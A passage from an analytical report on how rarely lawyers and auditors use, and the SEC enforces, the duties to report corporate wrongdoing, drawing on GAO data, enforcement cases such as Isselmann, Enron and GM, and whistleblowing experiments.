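The 79 firms asked the SEC to monitor reporting up for a few years before deciding whether to go further. Monitoring could show how often boards ignore their lawyers, but not whether managers would confide less if lawyers had to alert the SEC. Counting notices to the SEC would not show this either, because a low number could also mean that managers had stopped confiding in their lawyers.

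A good test would compare similar companies, some whose lawyers had an enforced duty to alert the SEC and some whose lawyers did not. The SEC could have set this up by introducing noisy withdrawal for a randomly chosen group of issuers a few years before the rest. Managers in that group would need to know about the duty and expect lawyers to follow it. Researchers with confidential access to the companies' records could then randomly sample difficult disclosure decisions and check whether managers had consulted a lawyer first and whether they had given the lawyer the important facts.

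The researchers would also have to measure violations independently, for example by having outside accountants re-examine a random sample of accounts from both groups. They could not rely on the SEC's case count, because notices would help the agency catch more violations even if companies were committing fewer. The bar's prediction would be correct if managers in the first group consulted lawyers less or told them less, and their companies broke the law more often. If those companies broke the law less often, the bar would be wrong about the overall effect, even if some managers had stopped asking for advice.

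## How rarely the duties are used and enforced

The SEC receives auditors' formal reports under section 10A, but there have been very few. Nobody knows how many reports lawyers make under Part 205, because those reports stay inside the company and may leave no written record. The SEC has brought a small number of cases against auditors who failed to report, and by 2022 it had brought none against a lawyer under Part 205.

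### About five reports a year

Section 10A's reporting duty first applied to financial years that began in 1996. GAO's first review, in February 2000, found that the SEC had received six reports by 14 December 1999. GAO's second review found another 23, which brought the total to 29 by 15 May 2003. The pace rose from one or two reports a year in the first four years to nearly seven a year between the two reviews. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, which implies roughly 145 reports in all.

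Federal agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before they collect information from ten or more people a year. The SEC let its clearance for section 10A reports lapse in June 2021 because it was receiving fewer than ten a year. It later asked for the clearance back in case the number ever reached ten.

The first 29 reports covered matters such as improperly recorded revenue and undisclosed stock option expenses. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every one. By May 2003 the SEC had taken action against 8 of the 29 companies, was still investigating 10 and had closed 11 cases without formal action. Some of those 11 companies had gone out of business, had left the stock market or had very few assets. Others satisfied the SEC by fixing the problem, for example by having someone review their quarterly accounts. Of the 19 cases the SEC had decided, 8, or about 42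 per cent, led to formal action.

By the same date the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. Five ended in suspensions of one to ten years, one ended in monetary penalties, and one was still in court. One of the earliest, from October 2000, concerned Solucorp Industries. According to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences*, Solucorp's managers had backdated a licensing agreement to move the fees into an earlier quarter. The accountant knew this and told a subsidiary's finance chief, but then gave the accounts a clean opinion. In 2002 a federal court in New York held that section 10A applies once an accountant knows of facts indicating that an illegal act may have occurred. The SEC did not have to show fraud or even recklessness by the accountant.

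The ruling made section 10A cases easier to win, and FindLaw expected the SEC might start bringing them regularly. In 2007 DiBianco and Lawrence described settlements with the auditors of Xerox, AremisSoft and Anicom. Some of these settlements may be among GAO's seven. It is hard to tell how often the SEC has enforced the duty since then, because consultancies' yearly counts combine section 10A cases with other cases against auditors.

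### Reports compared with auditor changes

About 8,230 operating companies filed annual reports with the SEC in 2023, according to the SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025). Five reports a year is therefore about 0.6 per thousand companies. Including the 3,254 investment companies that also file with the SEC lowers the rate to 0.4. The long-run rate was probably lower still, because there were more issuers in the past, about 18,200 in 2003.

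Auditor changes and major restatements, both of which are public, give a sense of scale. A company must announce a change of auditor on Form 8-K within four business days, as Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains. In a major restatement, a company announces that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has already published. The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) found that between 2005 and 2024 an average of 11 per cent of companies changed auditor each year and about 3 per cent made a major restatement.

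| Event | Per 1,000 operating companies a year | Events for each section 10A report |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10A report | 0.6 | 1 |
| Major restatement | About 30 | About 50 |
| Change of auditor | About 110 | About 180 |

The ratio of auditor changes to section 10A reports has hardly moved in two decades. The SEC received about 2,800 announcements of auditor changes in its 2002 financial year, according to GAO, but half of them came from companies that had to replace Arthur Andersen. Excluding those leaves about 1,400 changes, compared with nearly seven section 10A reports a year at the time, or about 200 to one.

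Most changes of auditor have nothing to do with wrongdoing, such as when a company wants a lower fee. But PCAOB staff found that 29 per cent of major restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11 per cent of all companies change auditor in a given year. This could be because the old auditor left over the accounting problem, or because the new one found it.

The comparison with restatements is more informative. The SEC regards even an unintentional failure to keep accurate books as illegal, so many restatements probably involved an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts. But an auditor usually does not have to make the formal report if the company corrects its accounts. Fifty restatements for every report is therefore roughly what one would expect if companies nearly always gave in once an auditor objected, or if auditors often missed the errors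 until later.

### Why auditors report so seldom

In 2000, the SEC and the auditors' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gave GAO different explanations for the low number of reports. The SEC's staff thought that managers resolved some problems in time, and that in other cases auditors decided that no report was required. The AICPA accepted only the first explanation, saying that low numbers were to be expected because managers or directors usually acted once an auditor raised a problem. It repeated this in 2003, though according to GAO it had never specifically studied the matter.

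The number of reports cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose auditors find *N* material illegal acts a year, companies correct a share *c* of them, and auditors report a share *h* of the rest. The SEC then receives *N* × (1 − *c*) × *h* reports. Very different invented figures give the same five reports:

| Illegal acts auditors find | Share companies correct | Left uncorrected | Share of those reported | Reports a year |
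|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 100 | 75% | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| 500 | 95% | 25 | 20% | 5 |

The law works perfectly in the first row, but in the other two, auditors fail to report 20 uncorrected illegal acts a year. Telling these cases apart would require a count of the earlier warnings that auditors give to audit committees, but section 10A does not require those warnings to be reported to the SEC.

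The best evidence on missed reports comes from the SEC's own search for them. By GAO's first review, the SEC had found seven further cases in which a report seemed to be required. It concluded that four did not appear to involve illegal acts that required one. The other three became active enforcement cases. If all three required a report, then nine reports had been due by the end of 1999, and the SEC had received six.

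A similar calculation is possible for May 2003, by which time the SEC had received 29 reports and brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. If the SEC was right in all seven cases and none of those companies was among the 29, at least 7 of the 36 required reports, or 19 per cent, were never filed. Any failures the SEC did not discover would raise that share, and it warned in 2000 that discovering them could take years because investigations are slow. The AICPA's explanation therefore cannot be complete, although the four cleared cases show that auditors who file no report have often done nothing wrong.

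By 2025 the SEC attributed the low numbers to the "high reporting threshold" in section 10A. This partly overlaps with the AICPA's explanation, since a formal report is due only if the company has failed to correct the problem. But the threshold also lets a reluctant auditor avoid reporting by deciding that an error is not material, that the company's remedy is good enough or that the facts are still unclear. Outsiders would find any of these judgments hard to challenge. According to the SEC, KPMG did not go to Xerox's full board until an investigation had begun.

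Auditors may also avoid a report by resigning. An auditor that resigns must still send its report, but even the SEC's 2025 statement leaves this out, as do some practitioners' summaries, so some auditors may believe that resigning is enough.

Other violations go unreported because the auditor never sees them, sometimes because it barely examined the accounts. An extreme example is BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC charged in May 2024 with deliberately failing to audit properly and falsifying its working papers. At least 1,625 public filings lacked the required quality review, according to King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* (2026).

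Prompt correction is probably the biggest reason the numbers are low, since most boards would rather correct the accounts than report to the SEC. But no one has measured its effect, and the SEC's cases show that some auditors had warnings and did nothing.

### No case under Part 205

In March 2022 Lee said that the SEC had "never brought a single case finding a violation" of the lawyers' reporting rule, which had then been in force for more than 18 years. A few months later Halper, Hogan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* that the SEC had never even alleged a violation. The SEC appears to have brought no case since, though a small settlement could have escaped notice.

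Lee cites John Coffee, who pointed out in 2012 that lawyers had been deeply involved in two scandals that came after the rule. In one, companies backdated stock options so that executives could buy shares at an earlier, lower price. By May 2007 the SEC had sued the former general counsels of four companies, including Apple, over this. It accused company lawyers of taking part in the fraud by altering or inventing records. It has not used Part 205 against lawyers who merely knew of a fraud and failed to report it.

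Later cases also rested on other grounds. In March 2024, for example, the SEC suspended a New York lawyer, Ellen McCarthy, because she had not remained independent of a company after preparing an independent compliance report on it (Dale, 2024).

Despite the lack of cases, Lee knew of lawyers who had reported up, and their reports had sometimes led to internal investigations. In 2025 the SEC went further and treated reporting up as "usual and customary" for lawyers who represent issuers well. But it said this to explain why the rule adds little paperwork, and it had not surveyed lawyers.

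The public can see how often one part of Part 205 is used, because companies mention their qualified legal compliance committees in their filings. The SEC estimates from filings made between January 2021 and September 2024 that about 346 issuers, or 3 per cent, had such a committee, compared with the 20 per cent it predicted in 2003. Companies had less reason to form one once the SEC shelved noisy withdrawal, and they may have seen little point in replacing a duty that nobody enforced.

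### The Isselmann settlement

The case that comes closest to enforcing a duty to report up concerned John Isselmann, general counsel of Electro Scientific Industries, a manufacturer in Portland, Oregon. On 12 September 2002, the company's finance chief and its controller secretly cancelled retirement and severance benefits for employees in Asia. This added $1 million to the quarter's results and turned a loss into a profit.

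Isselmann had no part in that decision, according to *John E. Isselmann, Jr* (2004), the SEC order that settled part of the case. Five days later, he was at a meeting where the finance chief told the audit committee that lawyers had approved the change. Isselmann knew he had not reviewed it or asked an outside lawyer to, but he did not challenge the statement. On 7 October, the company's lawyers in Japan told him in writing that the company could not cancel the Japanese benefits without the employees' consent.

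Isselmann tried to raise the subject that day at a meeting to check the quarterly report. When the finance chief objected, Isselmann dropped it, but gave him a copy of the advice afterwards. Before the company filed the report, a member of the audit committee asked about the item, and Isselmann again did not mention the advice. The company reported a profit of $158,000. Isselmann went to the audit committee on 1 April 2003, the day after he learned that the finance chief had cancelled the benefits late at night to offset an accounting error. The company later corrected that and other errors, which turned the quarter's profit into a loss of $3.4 million.

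Isselmann paid a $50,000 penalty without admitting the allegations, according to the SEC's *James T. Dooley, James E. Lorenz, III and John E. Isselmann, Jr*. A legal blog titled its post on the settlement *SEC Brings First “Up-The-Ladder” Case* (2004), but the post explained why that title was not quite right. Isselmann stayed silent before Part 205 existed, and he went to the audit committee four months before the rule took effect on 5 August 2003. The SEC therefore charged him with helping to cause a false quarterly report and with omitting material facts from what he told the auditors.

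The settlement shows that the SEC can sometimes punish a lawyer's silence without Part 205, so silence is somewhat less safe than the absence of cases under the rule suggests. But both charges depended on Isselmann's position. He helped review the quarterly report, and the rule about auditors applied to him as an officer of the company. An outside lawyer who had only read the Japanese advice and kept quiet might have faced neither charge. Part 205 could apply to that lawyer, and the blog's author expected "some commotion" if the SEC ever used it against a junior lawyer at an outside firm.

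### Why the SEC seldom pursues lawyers

Attorney-client privilege is the most obvious obstacle to enforcement. To prove that a lawyer failed to report, the SEC has to know what the lawyer read, what the lawyer told the general counsel and how the general counsel replied. Much of this is legal advice that the company can refuse to hand over. Halper and colleagues doubt that the SEC could judge such advice without invading privilege, unless the company had waived it or an exception applied.

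Companies sometimes give up privilege. Electro Scientific gave the SEC written materials from its internal investigation without claiming privilege, and the SEC cited this cooperation when it decided not to charge the company. A company's new managers may also gain a great deal by exposing a lawyer who kept quiet for the old ones. Privilege can therefore explain why cases would be rare, but it doesn't explain well why there have been none in almost two decades.

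The SEC would also have difficulty proving that a lawyer was aware of evidence that met Part 205's objective test. Halper and colleagues stress that whether a fact is material depends on the circumstances, and that courts themselves often disagree about it. An accused lawyer could call other experts to testify that they would have stayed silent too. Lawyers may also report orally, so the SEC might have to disprove a conversation that the lawyer claims to remember. Where the evidence of knowledge is very strong, the SEC can often charge the lawyer with aiding the fraud, a more serious accusation than failing to report it.

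The SEC has also held back by choice. Lee said that it still generally disciplines lawyers under Rule 102(e) only after a finding that they themselves broke the securities laws. She partly blamed the lack of clear federal norms of conduct, since state rules give little guidance on advising public companies. Halper and colleagues defend the restraint with the bar's earlier arguments about state regulation and clients' candour. They also doubt that the SEC can still add standards under section 307, because Congress's 180-day deadline for writing them passed in January 2003.

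That last point does not affect the SEC's existing rule, Part 205, and the lack of clear norms does not justify leaving it unused, because it is itself a specific federal standard. The SEC's restraint therefore seems to matter at least as much as the legal obstacles. It matters more because investors cannot sue under Part 205 themselves.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The total number of SEC accounting and auditing actions then fell sharply. The agency started only 10 in 2025, about a fifth of the yearly average over the previous eight years, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. Only four of them came after Paul Atkins became chairman in April. Cases often drop when a new administration takes over, but the SEC started 17 in the same part of 2017 and 30 in the same part of 2021.

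Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 33 PCAOB actions over the performance of audits in 2025, only five of them after the chair, Erica Williams, left in July. The PCAOB's total of 37 actions was still close to its average for 2020 to 2024 because Williams had been unusually active.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC accounting and auditing actions | About 31 | 10 |
| People and firms the SEC charged in them | 38 | 11 |
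| SEC monetary settlements | $907 million | $31 million |
| All PCAOB actions | 51 | 37 |
| PCAOB penalties over audits | $35.5 million | $17.6 million |

The SEC agreed to almost all of its $31 million in settlements in the first three weeks of January 2025, before the previous chairman left. The consultancy Brattle counted only cases against auditors and found that the two regulators together brought 39 in 2025, a third fewer than the year before.

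In early 2026 the SEC began hiring for a new enforcement group that will investigate auditors and violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. King & Spalding, a law firm, expected the group to increase the number of investigations and to take over much of the PCAOB's enforcement work. Since the start of 2021 the SEC had brought 50 separate actions against auditors, while the PCAOB had brought nearly four times as many. But by 31 March 2026 the PCAOB had announced no cases under its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who took office in February. It had lost many of its enforcement staff and was defending a lawsuit over whether its disciplinary system is constitutional.

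Court rulings have also made contested cases harder for the SEC. After the Supreme Court limited the SEC's use of in-house tribunals in *Jarkesy*, the agency dropped many pending Rule 102(e) cases against accountants, according to King & Spalding. But in January 2026, a federal district court upheld the SEC's power to bar professionals through such proceedings.

The new group may do little to enforce section 10A. The firm expected it to concentrate on the worst offenders, in line with Atkins's stated aim of pursuing those who "lie, cheat, or steal". Jones Day (2026) likewise saw the SEC turning towards intentional misconduct and away from cases based on negligence or liability without fault. The Solucorp ruling established that an auditor can break section 10A without intending to deceive. A lawyer can also break Part 205 by failing to act on evidence that any competent colleague would have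 taken seriously. Under these priorities, the SEC is least likely to pursue professionals who took no part in a fraud but failed to report it.

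## Whether a legal duty makes lawyers and auditors speak

Both sides in the dispute over noisy withdrawal mostly assumed that a duty would change what lawyers did. A third view is that a legal duty changes little by itself, because people who discover wrongdoing respond to what will happen to them if they speak or stay silent. On this view, their choice depends on whether the law protects them from dismissal, pays them for reporting or is likely to punish them for silence. Researchers have tested this more on employees and laboratory volunteers than on lawyers or auditors.

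### Duties, fines and rewards in experiments

Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared these approaches in *The incentives matrix* (2010), a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 American employees. Participants all imagined discovering the same fraud by their employer, but they read different descriptions of the law. Some read that it protected people who reported, and others that it required them to report, fined them for silence, or offered them a low or high reward.

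The type of law made a fairly small difference to participants' willingness to report. Those with a strong inner motivation were about equally willing under every type. Those with a weak inner motivation were most willing when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. Offering money sometimes reduced reporting, perhaps because it turned a moral act into a paid one.

Participants also thought they would report more readily than their colleagues, and that their colleagues would report more readily than strangers. They expected a high reward to motivate other people much more than a duty would (Feldman, 2011, *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*). But they thought better of someone who reported to avoid a fine than of someone who reported for a reward. This somewhat supports the argument that compulsion helps a lawyer by making a report look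 less disloyal.

The surveys measured what people said they would do, which predicts actual reporting poorly. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, therefore ran a laboratory experiment with real money and 505 participants in groups of five. Everyone started with 100 points, worth five euros. One member of each group could change the division so that he and a second member had 120 points each, a third had 60 and the other two still had 100. One of those two could take points away from him, but she learned what he had chosen only if someone told her. Whoever told her lost six points.

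Some groups had no incentive to report. In others, members read in the instructions that they were "obliged" to report, but there was no penalty for silence. The remaining groups had either a reward for reporting or a fine for silence, set at 10 or 50 points. The table shows the share of informed members who reported.

| | No incentive | Duty only | Reward of 10 | Reward of 50 | Fine of 10 | Fine of 50 |
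|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All informed members | 33% | 55% | 77% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Gained from the misconduct | 12% | 47% | 44% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Unaffected | 18% | 41% | 88% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| Lost from the misconduct | 71% | 76% | 100% | 94% | 93% | 100% |

A one-sentence instruction to report, with no fine or reward attached, raised reporting from 33 to 55 per cent, so the third view is wrong if it means that a bare duty does nothing. But fines and rewards raised reporting much more. The members who gained from the misconduct most resemble lawyers and auditors, who keep earning fees while the client stays happy. Among these members, the duty raised reporting from 12 to 47 per cent, but this was a change from two people to eight, with 17 people in each group.

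The fines worked under conditions that the SEC cannot reproduce. The experimenters fined every selected participant who had chosen silence. As Schmolke and Utikal point out, regulators usually want whistleblowers because they lack information themselves, so they seldom find the silent bystander either. If the chance of paying the 10-point fine had been only 50%, a participant would have expected to lose five points by staying silent and six by reporting.

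A penalty *F* outweighs the cost *C* of reporting only if the chance of being punished is greater than *C*/*F*. Suppose a law partner would lose $400,000 in income if reporting antagonised a client, and $4 million if the SEC barred him from practice. The threat outweighs his lost income only if he thinks the chance of being barred is above 10 per cent. With no known case under Part 205 in two decades, he has little reason to think it is that high.

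In a second experiment, with 364 participants and no incentives, Schmolke and Utikal varied who received the report. Members who had lost from the misconduct reported it 76 per cent of the time when the recipient had also lost, but only 41 per cent of the time when the recipient had gained. They had reason to hesitate, because recipients who had gained took an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, while those who had lost took 73. A board whose members own shares at an inflated price resembles the recipient who gained. Reporting up may therefore be less common when the whole company profits from the violation. This evidence is only suggestive, because whether the recipient had gained or lost did not significantly affect the other members' willingness to report.

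### Who exposes corporate fraud

Laboratory volunteers risk a few euros, while people who report corporate fraud may risk a career or a large client. To find out who speaks under those conditions, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder class actions, removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to identify who had first brought the fraud to light.

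In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees accounted for 17 per cent of these cases, short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) for 14.5 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators for 13 per cent each. Auditors accounted for 10.5 per cent, or about 16 cases, and the SEC for 7 per cent. The study did not count company lawyers separately.

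Auditors had better access to the accounts than any journalist, and for almost the whole period they also had a duty under section 10A. But half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent when someone else exposed it. Of the relationships that ended after the auditor had spoken, the company ended 91 per cent. Dyck and colleagues found no significant compensating gain in new clients.

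The auditors' share then rose from 6 per cent of cases before the reforms of 2002 to 24 per cent afterwards. Section 10A did not change, so something else must have caused the increase. Dyck and colleagues credit an auditing standard of October 2002 that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. But Congress had also just taken the choice of auditor away from managers and created the PCAOB, and Arthur Andersen had collapsed. The study cannot separate these causes, and it includes few auditor cases. Even so, it is the best evidence that the same reporting duty can produce very different amounts of reporting, depending on the other rules and circumstances auditors face.

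The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a board stopped before they became public. A lawyer or auditor who reported to the audit committee and got the accounts corrected would not appear in it. The 10.5 per cent figure therefore reflects who speaks once a company's internal controls have failed, and is little help in estimating how often reporting up succeeds.

### Enron's outside lawyers

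Enron concealed losses and debts partly through deals with partnerships run by its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Its main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, prepared documents for many of these deals and advised on how Enron's filings described them. A committee of Enron's board under William Powers examined the firm's role and reported in February 2002. Neal Batson, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, also investigated the firm's role and finished in November 2003.

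The board had allowed Fastow to run the partnerships despite his obvious conflict of interest, on condition that other executives reviewed the deals. In the spring of 2001 Jordan Mintz, a lawyer in Fastow's division, noticed that the company's president, Jeffrey Skilling, had not signed the approval forms. Mintz asked him to sign and got no answer. He then hired another law firm to look at the arrangements, but did not go to the directors.

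Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned on 14 August 2001. The next day Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, sent the chairman, Kenneth Lay, an anonymous letter saying she feared the company would collapse in accounting scandals. When she met Lay a week later, she advised him not to let Vinson & Elkins investigate, because the firm had worked on the deals. Lay and the general counsel, James Derrick, a former partner at the firm, chose it anyway. They agreed that the firm would not second-guess Arthur Andersen's accounting or analyse each transaction in detail.

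On 15 October the firm reported that the facts did not call for a wider independent investigation, although it warned that the deals looked bad and might lead to lawsuits. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge connected with the partnerships, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Powers's committee concluded that the limits on the inquiry had largely determined its result, and that the firm should have been more critical of Enron's disclosures. Batson thought there was enough evidence for a court to find that the firm had assisted breaches of duty by Enron's officers. The firm denied wrongdoing.

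Part 205 would probably have helped with Mintz's concern, because missing approvals for deals between a company and its finance chief are the kind of evidence that a lawyer must take to the general counsel, and then to the audit committee if nothing happens. It would have done much less about the October letter. A firm hired to investigate need not go to the board if it and the general counsel both reasonably believe that there was no violation. A court might have called that belief unreasonable, but only after the collapse. Watkins's warning had already reached the chairman, the general counsel and outside lawyers within weeks. It went no further because the people who received it had it judged by a firm that would have had to criticise its own work. A rule about who may investigate would have addressed that more directly than a duty to report.

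### General Motors and the ignition switch

Starting with the 2003 model year, General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the running position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's board commissioned Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade.

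Valukas's report of May 2014 shows that GM's lawyers had much of the evidence, but it was scattered across crashes they handled as separate claims. They met regularly to approve settlements, and only those above $5 million needed approval from the general counsel, Michael Millikin. From 2010, outside lawyers warned that juries might award punitive damages over airbags that had failed to open. In July 2011 the in-house lawyers met engineers and pressed for an investigation, which then made little progress for more than two years. In April 2013 lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, confronted a GM engineer with proof that someone had changed the ignition switch without changing its part number. Millikin did not learn of the defect until February 2014.

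The information stopped one level below the general counsel. Valukas described committees that passed the problem to one another, and a habit employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out. He did not find a deliberate plan to hide the defect from senior executives. GM dismissed 15 employees, including several lawyers.

Part 205 would probably not have made GM's lawyers report the safety defect. Lawyers who defend crash claims do not usually advise on SEC filings, and it is uncertain whether failing to report a safety defect is a "similar violation" under the rule. GM also had a duty to tell the federal road-safety regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect existed, but this didn't help because nobody had formally made that determination. The auditors could do little under section 10A, since even GM's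 own accountants did not know about the problem. The SEC found in 2017 that other staff had understood the safety problem by the spring of 2012, but that nobody told the accountants until November 2013. GM paid a $1 million penalty for this failure of its controls.

Millikin later told Congress that he would review every proposed settlement involving a death or serious injury. Anyone can recognise those events, whereas Part 205, section 10A and the road-safety law depend on someone first reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

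### Why professionals fail to reach the conclusion

Donald Langevoort, a law professor, argued in *Where Were the Lawyers?* (1993) that many lawyers who assist a fraud honestly do not see it. They form a picture of the client early and fit later facts into it. Once they have vouched for the client, changing their minds would mean admitting that their earlier work was wrong, so they explain the warning signs away. Such a lawyer never thinks that a duty to speak has arisen, so he does not weigh it against his fee.

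Sung Hui Kim, also a law professor, described the pressures on in-house lawyers in *The Banality of Fraud* (2005). As employees, they are used to obeying their superiors. As the company's agents, they come to share the aims of the managers who instruct them, and as members of a team, they conform to what colleagues seem to accept. Her account fits GM well, because each lawyer there could see that experienced colleagues had read the same files and were not alarmed.

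Motivated reasoning of this kind can also shape formal advice. Lee cites a Delaware judge who found in 2021 that lawyers had used "goal-directed reasoning" to write an opinion that let the company controlling Boardwalk Pipeline buy out other investors. The judge awarded about $700 million in damages, but the state's supreme court reversed his judgment in December 2022 because the company had been entitled to rely on its lawyers. The reversal illustrates Lee's complaint that a lawyer's advice can protect the people who wanted it.

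Langevoort and Kim draw mainly on general psychology, and their theories are hard to test on lawyers, who have an incentive to say afterwards that they noticed nothing. If Langevoort and Kim are right, however, the laboratory results exaggerate what duties and fines can achieve in practice. Schmolke and Utikal's participants knew exactly what the wrongdoer had done, but an auditor with a doubtful invoice or a lawyer with one ambiguous email must first decide whether there is anything to report. Part 205's objective test lets the SEC punish even an honest oversight, but the punishment can deter only if lawyers fear it early enough to read the evidence differently.

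### Protection from dismissal

Some lawyers do reach the conclusion and report it. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud, including those who tell only a superior. Two cases from the federal appeals court for the western states show how this protection applies to lawyers.

Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, a married couple, were in-house lawyers at International Game Technology, a maker of slot machines. They came to suspect that Anchor Gaming, which the company had bought, had concealed a weakness in a valuable patent before the merger. In November 2003 they raised this with the general counsel, who had held the same job at Anchor. The company dismissed them both within about four months.

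A trial judge threw out the couple's lawsuit, but the appeals court restored it in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009). The couple needed only a reasonable belief that there might have been a fraud. They did not have to prove it, or to have used the word "fraud" when they complained. The company argued that lawyers could not bring such a case without revealing privileged information. The court replied that the trial judge could protect that information without dismissing the case, and noted that when Congress passed section 307, it expected lawyers to report. A jury awarded the couple about $2.2 million in 2011.

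Sanford Wadler had been general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a maker of medical tests, for more than 20 years. In February 2013 he gave the audit committee a memo about possible bribery in China. Outside lawyers investigated and found no evidence to support his suspicions, and the company dismissed him that June. The company later cited a critical performance review, but computer records showed that the review was created after his dismissal.

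Bio-Rad tried to keep Wadler's legal work out of the trial. The judge allowed much of it in, partly because Part 205 lets lawyers use their reports in a case about their own compliance. In 2017 the jury awarded Wadler $2.96 million in lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019), the appeals court left both awards in place under California law but set aside the section 806 verdict in his favor because the judge had wrongly instructed the jury about which laws the section covers.

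Wadler also lost an extra award under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives whistleblowers double back pay, because the Supreme Court had held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A lawyer who does only what Part 205 requires, and reports no further than the board, therefore has weaker protection than one who also goes to the SEC.

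These cases make it safer for an in-house lawyer to report up, but the Van Asdales waited seven years for a verdict, and Wadler waited almost six for his appeal to end. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new protections of 2002 increased the share of frauds exposed by employees. Of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Section 806 protects employees, so it does nothing for an outside law or audit firm whose client leaves.

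### Awards that lawyers and auditors can seldom collect

Financial rewards have a better record than legal duties of getting people to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care had no larger share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, and the difference in exposure remained after they accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in companies.

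The Dodd-Frank Act created a similar programme at the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Research reported by Chicago Booth credits the programme with reducing the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards increased reporting without substantially weakening people's other motives, which is more encouraging than Feldman and Lobel's surveys. But very large rewards could backfire. In an economic model described in Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, managers stop telling employees about problems once the employees have too much to gain by reporting them, which is similar to the bar's worry about candour.

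The SEC's rules largely exclude the two professions from these awards. A lawyer ordinarily cannot collect for information from privileged communications or from representing a client, unless Part 205, a state's conduct rules or other law would allow the lawyer to disclose it. Reyes might qualify if she told the SEC about the distributors' letters to prevent serious harm to investors, but her state's bar might still discipline her. Courts can also be strict about what lawyers disclose. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a False Claims Act case against Quest Diagnostics and Unilab, a company Quest had bought, because Unilab's former general counsel had revealed more confidences than necessary.

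The rules bar auditors' tips that conflict with section 10A. They also exclude, with exceptions, what an independent accountant learns about a client's violations while doing other work that securities law requires. One exception applies once 120 days have passed since the accountant reported the matter to the audit committee or certain senior officers. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 under that exception to a company's own audit or compliance employee, after the company had not acted on an internal report.

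The exclusions have a sensible purpose. A lawyer who could earn millions by informing on a client would be dangerous to confide in, and an auditor might hold back a warning to sell it later. But the exclusions also deny lawyers and auditors the incentive that seems to work best on ordinary employees, and their duty to report, which the law does not impose on those employees, is weakly enforced.

### Separating the duty from its enforcement

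Nobody can tell from Part 205's record alone whether lawyers stay silent because a legal duty doesn't change their behavior or because nobody enforces this one. To find out, researchers would need to compare people with no duty, people with an unenforced duty and people with an enforced duty. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the duty alone, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of enforcing it.

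Schmolke and Utikal's experiment comes close to separating the effect of a duty from the effect of enforcing it, if its fines count as enforcement. Among all informed members, a duty without fines added 22 percentage points to reporting, and fines added another 36 to 39. Among those who had gained from the misconduct, the duty added 35 points and fines another 40 to 47. On these figures, enforcement accounts for somewhat more of the effect than the duty does. The 2002 reforms don't allow this comparison for lawyers, because duties, penalties and public attention all changed at about the same time.

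The SEC could create the missing comparison by changing how it enforces its existing rules, as it has done abruptly before. *Divide and Conquer* (Hill, 2009) reports that for more than 70 years the SEC investigated only lawyers who handled transactions and filings. In early 2008, after setting up a unit to pursue complaints of improper professional conduct, it brought its first case against a litigator based solely on such conduct. It needed no new rule because Rule 102(e) already covered litigators.

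If the SEC brought several well-publicised cases under Part 205, researchers could ask directors of listed companies, in confidence, how many warnings they had received from lawyers in the years before and after. They could ask the same of directors of large private companies, whose lawyers have no duty under the rule. If warnings rose only at the listed companies, the lack of enforcement was at least part of the reason for the earlier silence.

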